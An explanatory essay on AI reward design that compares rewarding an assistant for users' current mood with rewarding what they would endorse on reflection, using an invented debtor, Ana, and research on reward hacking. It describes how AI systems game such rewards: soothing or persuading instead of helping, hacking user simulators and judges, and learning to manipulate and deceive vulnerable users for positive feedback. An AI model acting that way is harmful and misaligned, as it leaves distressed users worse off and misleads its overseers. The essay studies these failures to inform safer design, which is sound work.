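# Basing an AI's empathic reward on what people would endorse instead of how they feel now

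## Rewarding an AI for how people feel, and how that reward is gamed

An empathic reward is a signal that rises when another being seems to be doing well and falls when it seems to be doing badly. A similar signal may be part of why people find it hard to see a friend miserable. Engineers can build one into an AI through reinforcement learning, in which a training program gives a system's outputs a numerical score, called the reward, and adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more common. That score can be an estimate of how a person feels. Calling the reward empathic does not imply that the AI itself feels anything.

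Rewarding an AI for how people feel is attractive because comforting someone has no correct answer that a program can check, as a math problem does. The person's mood is the closest available measure of how well the AI did.

In an invented case, Ana is distressed about her growing debts and talks to an AI assistant most evenings. The *target* of a reward is what its designers want it to track, here how well Ana is faring, which nobody can observe directly. The *evidence* is what the system does observe, here the words she types or her answer when the assistant asks how she is. An *estimator*, which is a learned model or some simpler procedure, turns the evidence into a number called the *proxy*, which training rewards. *Gaming* means raising the proxy without raising the target. A system may plan to do this, but training can also produce gaming without a plan by favoring whatever behavior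 raises the number.

The *anchor* is the standard a design uses for its reward, such as present mood or a person's considered judgment. A *current-state reward* is computed from Ana's present expressions, reports or estimated mood. Its weakness is that it can rise because Ana looks much calmer next week, even if she owes more.

### Sympathy Reward in people

People may already have something close to a current-state reward. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes works out how it would misfire. Byrnes studies the brain for insights that might help AI safety, and he treats it as a reinforcement learner with dozens of innate drives (pain is bad, eating when hungry is good). He proposes that one circuit produces four kinds of social reward, depending on whether the other person registers as a friend or an enemy and whether that person is thinking about you. One kind, which he calls Sympathy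 Reward, brings pleasure when a friend seems to feel pleasure and displeasure when a friend seems to suffer.

The signal depends on what a person believes about a friend's pain. Believing that a faraway friend is in pain is enough to set it off, but it does not go off when the person wrongly believes that a suffering friend is fine.

The circuit is a hypothesis. Byrnes first laid it out in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), where he describes his specific examples of social instincts as speculative and "oversimplified at best". But most of what follows doesn't depend on the anatomy, only on people finding the apparent suffering of others unpleasant and learning from what makes the unpleasantness stop.

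The unpleasant signal an observer gets from someone's suffering stops when the suffering is relieved, but it also stops when the observer looks away. Byrnes lists five ways the signal can fail to fire while someone suffers. The observer may not be thinking about the sufferer, may not register them as a person, may see them as an enemy, may see them as unimportant, or may wrongly believe they are doing well. Any of these could be an innocent mistake, but each also spares the observer something unpleasant, so people have a motive to make it. They avert their eyes or find reasons to believe the person is all right. Byrnes thinks the puzzle is why anyone keeps paying attention to a suffering friend, and he suggests that anxious, involuntary attention is one part of the answer.

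Numbing unhappy people is another way to game the reward. According to Byrnes, Sympathy Reward gives people some motive to put the unhappy into an Experience Machine (an imaginary device that supplies pleasant experiences in place of a real life) against their stated wishes, or to slip a magical antidepressant into their drinks. He mentions lobotomies as a historical case. He adds that people mostly hold back because a separate drive for approval counteracts this motive.

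In the numbing cases, the person does feel less bad, and the reward follows from an accurate reading of their mood. More careful observation would help against looking away, and perhaps against rationalizing, but not against numbing, where the fault is in what the reward is anchored to. Whether numbing counts as gaming depends on the target, since drugging Ana would be a success if the target were mood.

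People can also mislead an AI about how they feel. Byrnes points out that someone who knows an observer cares about her feelings has a reason to display whichever feelings bring help. This would apply whether the observer is a friend or an AI.

Numbing applies fully to a chatbot, but not all the other ways of gaming the reward do. People can earn or escape Sympathy Reward just by thinking, and Byrnes notes that most reinforcement learning in AI does not work that way. A separate program computes the chatbot's reward, and the chatbot can't look away as a person can. It can still change the evidence that reaches the program, for instance by steering the conversation away from the debts until Ana stops bringing them up.

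### Training a language model on a simulated user's mood

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *RLVER*, built something close to a pure current-state reward for a language model. A second language model plays the user. Its prompt contains a persona, a background story with some trouble in it, and a hidden intention, such as wanting someone to listen. After each reply from the model in training, the simulator writes out what the reply was trying to convey, whether it suits the hidden intention, and how the character feels about it. It then moves an emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100, up or down by at most 10 points. The reward for the whole conversation is

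r = e_T / 100,

where e_T is the emotion score after the last turn. A talk that ends at 80 earns 0.8, and the training algorithm shifts the model toward the kind of talk that ends higher.

The prompt defines "emotion" as a blend of participation and feeling that represents whether the character enjoys the current dialogue and is engaged in it. This is narrower than mood and much narrower than welfare. The character's trouble is a fixed passage of text, and the story stops when the conversation does, so no reply can pay off a debt or mend a quarrel. If Ana were the character, the simulation would not cover what happened to her the next week. A sound repayment plan and a pleasant evasion could get different scores only if the simulated Ana enjoyed them differently.

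The design rewards flattery in only some scenarios. Of the 500 training scenarios, 58 feature a user who wants genuinely helpful advice, and 132 feature one who wants guided self-reflection or a critical analysis of what went wrong. In another 66, the user believes they are not at fault and wants the other person to agree, so the way to score high is to agree, whatever the facts. *Position* (2026), which argues for optimizing language models for their users' well-being, describes how models trained on labels that favor affirmation come to conflate emotional support with endorsing the user's beliefs. It cites reports of assistants that kept affirming users' ideas that were detached from reality, even when the users voiced fear about those ideas.

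The training worked very well by its own measure. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, went from 13.3 to 79.2 on a benchmark of 100 separate scenarios, close to the 82.4 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading commercial model at the time. The share of conversations that ended in failure fell from 76% to 9%. But the same kind of simulator, running on the same underlying model, supplied both the training reward and the grades.

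The model also became more empathy-oriented. On a scale from solution-oriented (−5) to empathy-oriented (+5), it began well on the solution side and ended at +4.08. Deep empathy, as Wang and colleagues classify it, became more than eight times as frequent, while advice stayed rare in every run. They read this as progress from shallow solutions to genuine empathy, and they count advice among the "low-effort shortcuts" that the reward discourages. The scores partly support their reading. Early in training, advice lowered the simulated user's score, but by the end of the best run, the little advice that remained raised it, which suggests better timing. Still, the reward doesn't measure whether the advice would work. We would also expect a drift from solutions toward empathy if training had selected for soothing someone in Ana's position, and these results cannot separate the two explanations.

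Wang and colleagues also claim that their reward resists hacking. They cite the variety of their simulated users and show that the better models did not get their higher scores by writing longer replies, which rules out one way of gaming the reward.

An outside retest produced less favorable results. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared the RLVER model with its untrained base, using three newer language models as judges. The first row below shows the simulated-user benchmark. EQBench3 grades role-play and the analysis of transcripts, and EMPA grades empathy fitted to a particular persona.

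| Benchmark | Untrained base, by judge | After RLVER training, by judge |
|---|---|---|
| SentientBench | 9.1 / 7.6 / 31.9 | 46.5 / 53.1 / 65.0 |
| EQBench3 | 42.5 / 43.4 / 32.1 | 44.2 / 44.0 / 32.0 |
| EMPA | 15.4 / 16.0 / 23.0 | 26.1 / 14.7 / 19.2 |

*Judges in order: DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Pro, GPT-5.5.*

The model still raised a simulated user's score much more than its base model did. But it barely improved on EQBench3, and its EMPA score rose under one judge and fell slightly under the other two. Huang and colleagues are promoting a rival method, so they benefit from weak baselines, and a lower score from a new judge may only mean that the judge is harsher. Even so, the results are roughly what one would expect if much of the original gain was skill at pleasing one kind of simulated listener.

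*OdysSim* (2026), a project to build models that simulate human behavior, found that some of the most heavily assistant-tuned models, including Gemini-3.1-Pro and Claude-Opus-4, were among the worst at simulating real users, because their agreeable tone differs from how people behave. A simulated Ana who runs on such a model may cheer up too easily. But a stricter simulator can make training less effective. Wang and colleagues tried a more reserved simulator, which responded favorably to 33.1% of support strategies, compared with 52.4% for the ordinary one. Models trained with the reserved simulator scored lower than those trained with the ordinary one, even when the reserved simulator did the grading (44.7 against 59.6 for models with explicit reasoning). They suggest that a reserved user gives a weak model too little feedback to learn from, which would give developers a practical reason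 to prefer lenient simulators.

AI systems have gamed simulators and judges in related settings. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports "user-simulator hacking" by an agent trained to carry out tasks for a simulated customer. The agent's reward rose quickly in training, where the simulator's replies had little randomness. In tests with a different simulator, its score on retail tasks peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) rewarded a companion chatbot whenever a language model judged its replies to sound human. The reward kept climbing while the chatbot produced strange outputs that fooled the judge. They also object to SAGE, the simulator framework that RLVER uses, because the same system plays the user and scores the conversation. Neither experiment based its reward on mood, so they are evidence about RLVER only by analogy.

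In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users, the equivalent of a thumbs-up. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get positive feedback. When only 2% of users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else. An average satisfaction score would hardly reveal this, and people in distress are plausibly among those it would harm.

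Later designs have refined the scoring. In *EmoLLM* (2026), one part of the reward is the predicted improvement in the user's emotional state from the start of the dialogue to its end. *MICA* (2026) represents the user's unmet needs for empathy as a point in space and rewards each reply for moving that point toward the origin, where the needs count as fully satisfied. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tracks both negative emotion and the user's relation to the model (roughly, trust and willingness to engage), because relieving someone's mood is different from improving the relationship. The reward for each turn is half the fall in negative emotion plus half the rise in the relation score, both divided by 100, and a further reward depends on the final state. This training raised the score of Qwen3-8B, another small open model, from −22.4 to +22.4 on the paper's benchmark, where zero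 means that the user ended where they started.

EIBench does block one way to game the reward. Each scenario has a realistic level of success, and the final score gives the model nothing extra if the user ends up happier than that. When the user presses the model to give up a boundary, success means the user becomes less frustrated while the model keeps the boundary. Huang and colleagues instead let the scoring criteria change from turn to turn, with some weight on strengthening the user's ability to move forward. That would favor solving Ana's problem more than a mood score alone does. But a language model still awards those points by reading the reply, before Ana has phoned any creditors. All of these designs take their evidence from the conversation, and a user can leave it calm and trusting with their problem unchanged.

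### Three other anchors, and Ana's four outcomes

A different response is to change what the estimator estimates. Some designs base the reward on *idealized preferences*, meaning what a person would want under improved conditions such as full information and clear reasoning. Others use the judgment of the *later self*, the same person once she knows the outcome. A third group removes the AI's influence from the standard. These designs either consult an *uninfluenced judge*, the person as she would be if the AI had not affected her beliefs or preferences, or compare her life with a *baseline*, the course of events without the AI's action.

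Ana's case shows how much these standards can differ. Her assistant can do nothing, solve (help her with the debts), soothe (distract and reassure her), or persuade (talk her into not minding the debts). Ana and the numbers below are invented. All scales run from 0 to 10; high distress is bad and a high rating is good.

| What the assistant does | Distress Ana shows next week | Ana's own rating after a year | Rating by an informed, uninfluenced Ana | Current-state reward (10 − distress) |
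|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Solve | 7 | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Soothe | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Persuade | 4 | 9 | 2 | 6 |

Solving hardly lowers Ana's distress in the first week, because she has to start by opening the letters and adding up what she owes. A current-state reward of 10 minus distress is therefore 2 for doing nothing, 3 for solving, 6 for persuading and 8 for soothing, so soothing wins. Ana may well feel as calm as she looks, but both of the other ratings give soothing a 3, one point less than doing nothing. Solving would win under the current-state reward only if a week of dealing with creditors left Ana calmer than a week of distraction.

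## How to tell whether a weak point has been removed or only moved

Replacing mood with a better anchor would improve the target for Ana's assistant, but training would still reward a number that an estimator computes from evidence. So the same questions apply to any replacement: what is the target, what evidence bears on it, and which estimator turns that evidence into a reward?

An AI can game the result in three ways. It can change the views of the person whose verdict counts. If the anchor is Ana's own rating a year from now, the assistant can talk her into not minding the debts, and she will sincerely give a high rating. It can also distort the evidence by getting Ana to report something other than her real verdict, or to judge on a false account of what she owes. Or it can exploit the estimator's errors by finding replies that score higher than they should, as Zhang and colleagues'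 companion chatbot did when the judge gave its strange outputs high scores.

A remedy removes a weak point if it closes one of these routes and opens no other. It only moves the weak point if the AI can now get the same undeserved reward through a different part of the design.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish between tampering with the reward function (including the human feedback that trains it), tampering with the function's inputs, and gaming a function that was wrong to begin with. In one of their examples of input tampering, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, so it stops driving. These categories are harder to separate with people. If the assistant tells Ana that her creditors will probably give up, and she stops minding the debts,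 it has misled her and may also have changed her, so a designer needs to check for both.

### A safe target with unsafe evidence

Suppose the designers choose as their target whether Ana would have approved of leaving the debts alone on Monday, before the assistant had said anything about them. Nothing the assistant does later can change that, so the target is safe. But nobody asked her on Monday. The designers have only her answer from Tuesday, after an evening of reassurance that could have changed it.

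The assistant leaves the debts alone, and its reward is the estimated probability that Monday's Ana would approve. The estimator starts at 0.5. It assumes that people who would approve answer "I'm fine with it" 80% of the time, and that people who would not approve give the same answer 20% of the time. If Ana gives that answer, Bayes' rule (the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence) raises the estimate to

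0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8,

and any other answer lowers it to 0.2. Now suppose that an evening of reassurance makes 90% of people say they are fine, whatever they thought on Monday. Their answers then carry no information about Monday, and the estimate ought to stay at 0.5. Instead, the average reward is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. Training would reinforce the reassurance even though the target never moved.

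The designers could have fixed this with better evidence, for instance by asking Ana on Monday. They could also fix it with a better estimator if they knew how strongly reassurance affects what people say.

### When an AI gains from controlling something

Designers can use causal influence diagrams to find such openings before training starts. A diagram has nodes for the agent's decision, its utility (here, the reward) and whatever else matters, with arrows from causes to effects and no loops. Arrows into the decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. Under a current-state reward, one path in Ana's diagram runs from the assistant's reply to how she feels, then to what she types, then to the reward. A longer path runs from the reply to her debts before reaching how she feels.

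Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, define when an agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X, meaning that controlling X is a way for it to gain utility. The condition is that, under every optimal policy and given what the agent knows,

E[U with X as decision d would make it] ≠ E[U],

where U is utility and E is the expected value. On the left, X takes the value it would have had under some decision d, while everything else runs as the optimal policy has it. If expected utility differs, the agent's effect on X matters to it. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through X to utility.

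The test can rule out an incentive, but finding a path shows only that an incentive is possible. The diagram also doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. Ana's debts and her mood both lie on paths to the reward, but the diagram doesn't show that soothing her is the easier way to earn it. The designer also has to know the causal structure in advance, although part of it follows from how they built the reward. *MONA* (2025) uses the same criterion to identify which later states and rewards an agent has no incentive to control.

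Everitt, Carey and colleagues apply the criterion to a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The user's opinions lie on a path from the posts to the clicks, so the system may gain by shifting them, perhaps toward strong emotions that make clicks easier to predict. They propose rewarding the system for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts. Changing the real user's opinions then no longer affects the reward, so the system has no incentive to do it.

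This stops the system from raising its reward by changing the person, but the reward then depends more on the model that predicts the person's clicks. Everitt and colleagues add that this model must predict what the original user would click, without including the effects of earlier posts. If it were trained on data from users whom an older recommender had already stirred up, it would reward posts that suit stirred-up people. Even if the model avoided this problem, the system could look for posts whose clicks the model overestimates.

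Removing an incentive doesn't remove the influence either. The recommender's posts still affect opinions as a side effect, and the definition deliberately excludes side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) points out that we can be certain an agent can't cause an outcome only if no path leads from its decision to that outcome. An assistant that talks to Ana most evenings can hardly meet that condition.

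The work on reward tampering applies these diagrams to a design much like the one with Monday's Ana, which Everitt and colleagues call direct learning. The reward depends on the user's actual preferences, which the agent can't see or change, and the agent learns about them from what the user says and does. The agent has no reason to bias this evidence, only to make it more informative, if three assumptions hold: the evidence affects the world only through the agent's actions, the preferences don't affect how the world changes, and the reward doesn't depend on the evidence.

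The first two assumptions are doubtful for Ana. What she cares about affects what she does about her debts, and saying that she doesn't mind them may make her less likely to open the letters. An incentive to gather information also isn't always harmless. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) separates incentives to control a variable directly from incentives to control it for information. In its fitness-tracker example, the agent has an incentive to control physical activity directly, but has an incentive to control the step count and the tracker's firmware only for information. Everitt and colleagues warn that an agent seeking information might forcefully interrogate the user.

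The estimator is harder to fix. A direct learner needs a likelihood function, which gives the probability of each thing Ana might say, given her preferences and what the AI has done. Nobody observes her preferences, so the AI can't learn this function from data within the model, and the designer has to supply it. One proposal assumes that people pursue their goals more or less rationally, but that may not be true of people whose answers the AI has tampered with. The 80% and 20% in Ana's example may also be wrong if the AI has tampered with her answers.

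Everitt and colleagues also discuss basing the reward on the agent's own beliefs about the world, a remedy for misleading evidence that they credit to Bill Hibbard. An assistant that had coaxed cheerful messages out of Ana might still have an accurate internal estimate of her debts. But the weak point then moves to whatever reads the beliefs, since the agent may be able to enter belief states that the reward function misinterprets. Getting an AI to reveal what it knows is a separate research problem called eliciting latent knowledge, and *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) also uses causal influence diagrams to formalize it.

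### Steering what the AI learns about its goal

An AI that learns its reward from people while acting on them can affect which reward it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two properties that limit this. The paper treats learning as a rule that takes the complete history of an interaction and assigns a probability to each reward function the AI might have to pursue.

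A learning process is *unriggable* if the AI cannot shift, on average, the reward function it will end up with. Formally, for every history so far h, the sum over complete histories H

Σ P(H | h, π, ξ) · e(H)

is the same for every policy π. Here ξ stands for the AI's prior beliefs about its environment, and e(H) is the probability-weighted average of the reward functions after history H.

A process is *uninfluenceable* if the right reward function depends only on facts about the environment, and the history merely helps the AI discover those facts. Formally,

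P(R | H) = Σ P(R | μ) · P(μ | H, ξ),

where the sum runs over the possible environments μ.

The running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as settling which career to value. Banking is easier to succeed at. If the child knows that the mother will answer "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the goal by choosing which parent to ask. The process is uninfluenceable if the parents are sure to give the same answer and the child doesn't know what it will be.

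Armstrong and colleagues ran this as a small grid game. The agent asks a parent by walking to their square, and each step lowers its reward by 0.1. Picking up money is worth 10 under the banker reward, and picking up a stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor reward. An agent that asks nobody gives each reward function a probability of one half. The experimenters count the mother's answer as correct and compare the ordinary agent with one that pursues whichever reward the mother would name if asked.

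| What the parents will say | Learning process | What the ordinary agent does | Reward by its own count | Reward by the mother's answer | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Unriggable but influenceable | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
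| Both the same, either answer equally likely | Uninfluenceable | Asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

The case where both parents would say "doctor" is the most worrying for Ana. The agent can already predict the answer, but it avoids asking because the answer would commit it to the less rewarding job. An assistant that expected Ana to want help with her debts could similarly earn a high reward by never raising the subject.

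Riggable learning can lead an agent to choose something worse by every standard it might adopt. In a simpler version of the example, without the grid, suppose that asking the mother costs an extra 1 under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because becoming a banker then yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father leads to medicine and a reward of 1. But under either reward function, asking the father would have scored 1 more. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never makes such a sacrifice, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabeling of its reward functions.

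An agent can still manipulate an unriggable learning process. In one chess example, a coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two rewards. Each reward remains equally likely, so the process is still unriggable, but the agent now gets its reward by losing, which is much easier than winning.

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but the converse holds only in a weaker sense. Any unriggable process has the same average reward functions, and so the same optimal behavior, as some uninfluenceable process, if we allow a larger set of possible environments that yields the same predictions. That matching process can be artificial. For the child whose parents answer independently, the one Armstrong and colleagues construct uses 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward as its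 reward function when both parents say "banker". An AI can therefore learn the wrong thing even when it can't steer its learning.

Both properties also depend on the prior ξ. Under the assumptions of the estimator in the Monday example, the average estimate stays at 0.5 whatever the assistant does, so the assistant can't steer it. The actual average rises to 0.74 because those assumptions leave out the effect of reassurance.

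Armstrong and colleagues show that any learning process can be made uninfluenceable with a counterfactual. If an AI is told to maximize whatever reward someone will have written in an envelope an hour from now, it has an incentive to write the note itself. Telling it to maximize the reward that someone would have written if nobody had switched the AI on removes that incentive. But nobody can observe that counterfactual reward, so an estimator has to predict it. Everitt and colleagues note that an AI can learn to do this if the causes of what the person writes are learnable and work the same way with and without the AI's influence. The method also limits flexibility, because a process that people can modify as it runs is almost certainly riggable.

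### Why almost any imperfect proxy can be gamed

None of this shows how accurate an estimator has to be. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when raising a proxy could ever lower the true reward. Write J₁(π) and J₂(π) for the expected total reward of a policy π under two reward functions. The pair is *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

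J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

In Ana's case, the current-state reward is 3 for solving and 8 for soothing, while her informed, uninfluenced rating is 8 for solving and 3 for soothing. The two functions rank these options in opposite order, so the pair is hackable.

A pair of reward functions is unhackable for uninteresting reasons if one of them is *trivial*, meaning it gives every policy the same expected reward, or if the two are *equivalent*, meaning they rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all stochastic policies (those that can choose actions at random), every unhackable pair is of one of these kinds. So if neither the proxy nor the target is trivial and they rank any policies differently, some change of policy will raise the proxy and lower the target.

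This requirement is hard to meet, even for a very cautious proxy for Ana that gives 1 for solving and 0 for anything else. If the assistant must pick one of its four options outright, the proxy never reverses her informed ranking, which also puts solving first. But if the assistant can randomize, the two can disagree. A policy that solves one time in ten and persuades the other nine scores 0.1 on the proxy, more than the 0 for doing nothing. On Ana's informed rating, it scores 0.1 × 8 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.6, less than the 4 for doing nothing. Language models usually sample their replies at random, so they are closer to this second case.

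The proof relies on expected reward being linear in how often a policy takes each action in each state. Each policy is a point in a space of these frequencies, and each reward function divides that space into flat, parallel layers of equal reward. Unless the two reward functions' layers line up, some small change in policy raises one expected reward and lowers the other. Considering only good policies doesn't prevent this, because the theorem applies to any set with some volume in this space, including the set of all policies within a fixed margin of the best and the set of all nearly deterministic policies.

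Skalse and colleagues find that a useful but imperfect unhackable proxy always exists for a finite set of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds that the policies' frequencies must not all lie on one line, a condition missing from their statement. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves a reward unhackable relative to just two policies, the reward's optimal policy and a reference policy. This helps check that training hasn't made things worse than the reference, but it doesn't cover other policies the system might learn.

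*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the result to models of how the world responds to an agent. These include simulated users like the one Wang and colleagues trained against, and any predictor of how Ana's year would go. A model is exploitable if it ranks one policy above another when the order is reversed in the real world. Over any policy set with volume, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it is trivial or ranks the policies exactly as they rank in reality. Unlike with rewards, restricting the AI to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that a safe imperfect model exists.

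### How bad the gaming gets

Hackability is a yes-or-no property, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. A training run may never come near the policies that the proxy misjudges. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts harmless disagreements. For example, a dishwashing robot that solved climate change would do badly on its proxy and very well by human values, but there is no need to worry that training will produce one.

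*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition of hacking closer to what designers fear. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulation. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates with the true reward under that policy, and hacking occurs when optimizing the proxy produces less true reward than the base policy did. Suppose Ana's assistant, before training, does nothing half the time and solves her problem the other half. When it solves the problem, her mood is 3 instead of 2 and her informed rating is 8 instead of 4, so mood looks like an excellent proxy. After training on mood, the assistant soothes her instead, which raises her mood to 8 but gets an informed rating of only 3, half the untrained assistant's average of 6.

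Stopping optimization early may avoid some damage. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a single parameter that sets how hard a system optimizes its proxy. Under fairly general conditions, as this parameter increases, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. If the true reward rises and then falls, its peak is the "hacking threshold". This theorem doesn't locate the threshold, and finding it requires some measure of the true reward, which Ana's designers lack.

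*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* does put a limit on the damage from an imperfect model. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest gap between the model's probabilities for what happens next and the real ones, over all situations and actions. If the AI plans over an effective horizon of N steps, the model cannot rank one policy above another by more than about δN² in total reward when the other is really better by more than that amount. The maximum total reward is N, so the limit is about δN as a share of the maximum. With δ = 0.001, that is 1% over 10 steps and 10% over 100. If each step is one of Ana's evenings, it is over a third for a full year. The real reversals may be much smaller than these limits. But δ comes from the situation that the model predicts worst, and a model of Ana is unlikely to be within 0.001 in every conversation she could have.

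## What it means to want something on reflection

Suppose the AI's designers base the reward on Ana's idealized preferences instead of her mood. Even a perfect model of Ana would need a definition of those preferences in order to predict them. The invented case already includes ratings by an informed, uninfluenced Ana, but it leaves open how she became informed and what makes her ratings correct.

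Philosophers face the same question when they ask what makes a life go well. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but wouldn't benefit from it, because the two of them are incompatible and she doesn't know it. Someone else may have no desire for pineapple but love it at the first taste. Sobel is a subjectivist about well-being: he thinks a thing is good for a person *because* she has the right sort of desire for it. On the opposing view, a desire is at best a sign that the thing is good anyway. Subjectivists therefore have to say which desires are the right sort, and the most influential of them have chosen the desires a person would have under better conditions.

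### From ideal observer to informed advisor

In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed a moral theory in which calling an act right means saying that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Such an observer knows every non-ethical fact and can vividly imagine all of them at once. He is also disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but otherwise a normal human being. He would be poorly suited to judging what is good for Ana in particular, because he cares no more about her than about her creditors. The theory also gives no verdict when two ideal observers would react differently.

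In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counts a person's desire as rational if it would survive, or arise from, what he calls cognitive psychotherapy. The person does this without a therapist, by repeatedly bringing the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at an appropriate time. Brandt describes the process as "maximal criticism and correction by facts and logic" (quoted in Loeb 1995). His example is a Harvard professor with a job offer in Los Angeles. As Velleman retells it in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988), the professor would already prefer the new job if the thought of leaving Harvard didn't appall him, and cognitive psychotherapy may well extinguish that aversion. Ana's dread of opening envelopes looks like a similar aversion.

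A stubborn enough desire passes Brandt's test, however strange it is, because he counts a desire as irrational "only to the extent that repeated self-stimulations would actually diminish it". *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* quotes this remark and objects that "actually" adds nothing, since Brandt is describing a process that nobody carries out. Brandt could answer that the outcome still depends on the person's actual psychology. If Ana's dread would outlast every exposure to the facts, it passes the test, even if we can imagine a different Ana who would lose it.

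In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi separates actual preferences, which show up in what people choose and say, from informed ones. Informed preferences are those a person would have if she had all the relevant information and made full use of it. Harsanyi wanted a measure that utilitarians could add up across people, but adding up informed preferences can count some people's welfare twice. If Ana's informed preferences include her brother's welfare for its own sake, for example, his welfare counts once through her preferences and again through his own. *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* makes this objection and concludes that Harsanyi's reasons for moving from actual to informed preferences should have led him on to happiness. That would bring the designers of an empathic reward most of the way back to using how people feel, although happiness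 over a lifetime is still very different from looking calm next week. A defender of informed preferences can instead leave out the ones that concern other people. Sobel, who is sympathetic, admits that it has proved difficult to say exactly which desires to leave out.

Peter Railton's version, from two papers of 1986, is the one that later critics discuss most. Take an actual person, A, and give him unlimited powers of thought and imagination, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and flawless instrumental rationality (skill at choosing means to his ends). Call the result A+. Then

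X is good for A if A+ would want A to want X, were A+ in A's actual condition and circumstances.

Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveler who feels ill and wants milk. Zhuang (2025) explains in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* that a fully informed Lonnie would know that clear liquids would help and milk would not, so he would want the real Lonnie to want clear liquids. If the real Lonnie happens to drink something clear and feels better, he may choose it next time. Railton thinks people's wants often shift toward what is in their interest in this way.

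### Why the advisor's own wants are not the advice

Ana's unopened letters show why Railton's formula has two layers of wanting. A fully informed Ana already knows what every letter says and how much she owes, so she doesn't want to open them. If the assistant gave the real Ana whatever the informed Ana wanted for herself, it would leave the letters sealed. But if asked what someone in the real Ana's position should want, the informed Ana would say that she should open the letters. Inferring what is good for a person from what someone in a different situation wants is a form of what philosophers call the conditional fallacy.

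The second layer doesn't always avoid the fallacy. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007), a blog post, describes a man whose strongest desire is never to become less intelligent, and who would rather die than let that happen. His informed counterpart has the same desire but a far better mind. The counterpart would want to die if he found himself in the real man's condition, because that would be a catastrophic decline for him, even though the real man hasn't declined at all.

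The post offers two repairs. One, which it credits to Liz Harman, holds fixed what the desire refers to, so that even the counterpart wants only to be no stupider than the real man is. The other changes the question from what the counterpart would want if he *became* the real man to what he wants on the supposition that he is the real man and always has been. A commenter objected that being the real man includes not having the counterpart's knowledge. The author answered that people can compartmentalize what they know, as children do when they pretend. Either repair seems to work here, but the case shows how much can depend on wording. A designer who had a model play the informed Ana could get different advice from "if you became her" and "suppose you are her".

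A reward based on Railton's formula depends on four assumptions that critics have attacked separately. One mind must be able to grasp the lives open to Ana. Grasping the facts must settle what she wants. What she then wants must have authority over what is good for the real Ana, who doesn't know those facts. And there must be one correct way to improve her, or at least several that lead to the same answer.

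### Could one person compare all the lives open to her?

Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach is unworkable. Ana could learn about a possible life by hearing a description of it or by living it. A description leaves out whatever only experience can teach. If she lives the lives one after another, the early ones change how she experiences the later ones. Sobel's example is a first kiss. After many kisses, she can no longer experience one as someone who has never kissed anybody. Wiping her memory after each life would solve that problem, but she would then have separate verdicts, each reached with knowledge of only one life, and no obvious way to combine them.

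*Full Information Accounts of the Good* (Rosati, 1995) questions the common hope that we could evaluate our options well if we had enough information about all of them at once. Rosati doubts that any one person could hold all that information, because no single personality could appreciate every life from the inside. What a life is like depends on the traits of the person living it, and the traits that let someone see the appeal of a settled life may stop her from seeing the appeal of a reckless one.

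Loeb's worries are more practical. Learning enough could take a person several lifetimes, and each new piece of information might reverse her previous judgment. We could limit the information to the science of her day, but then what is good for her would depend implausibly on when she was born.

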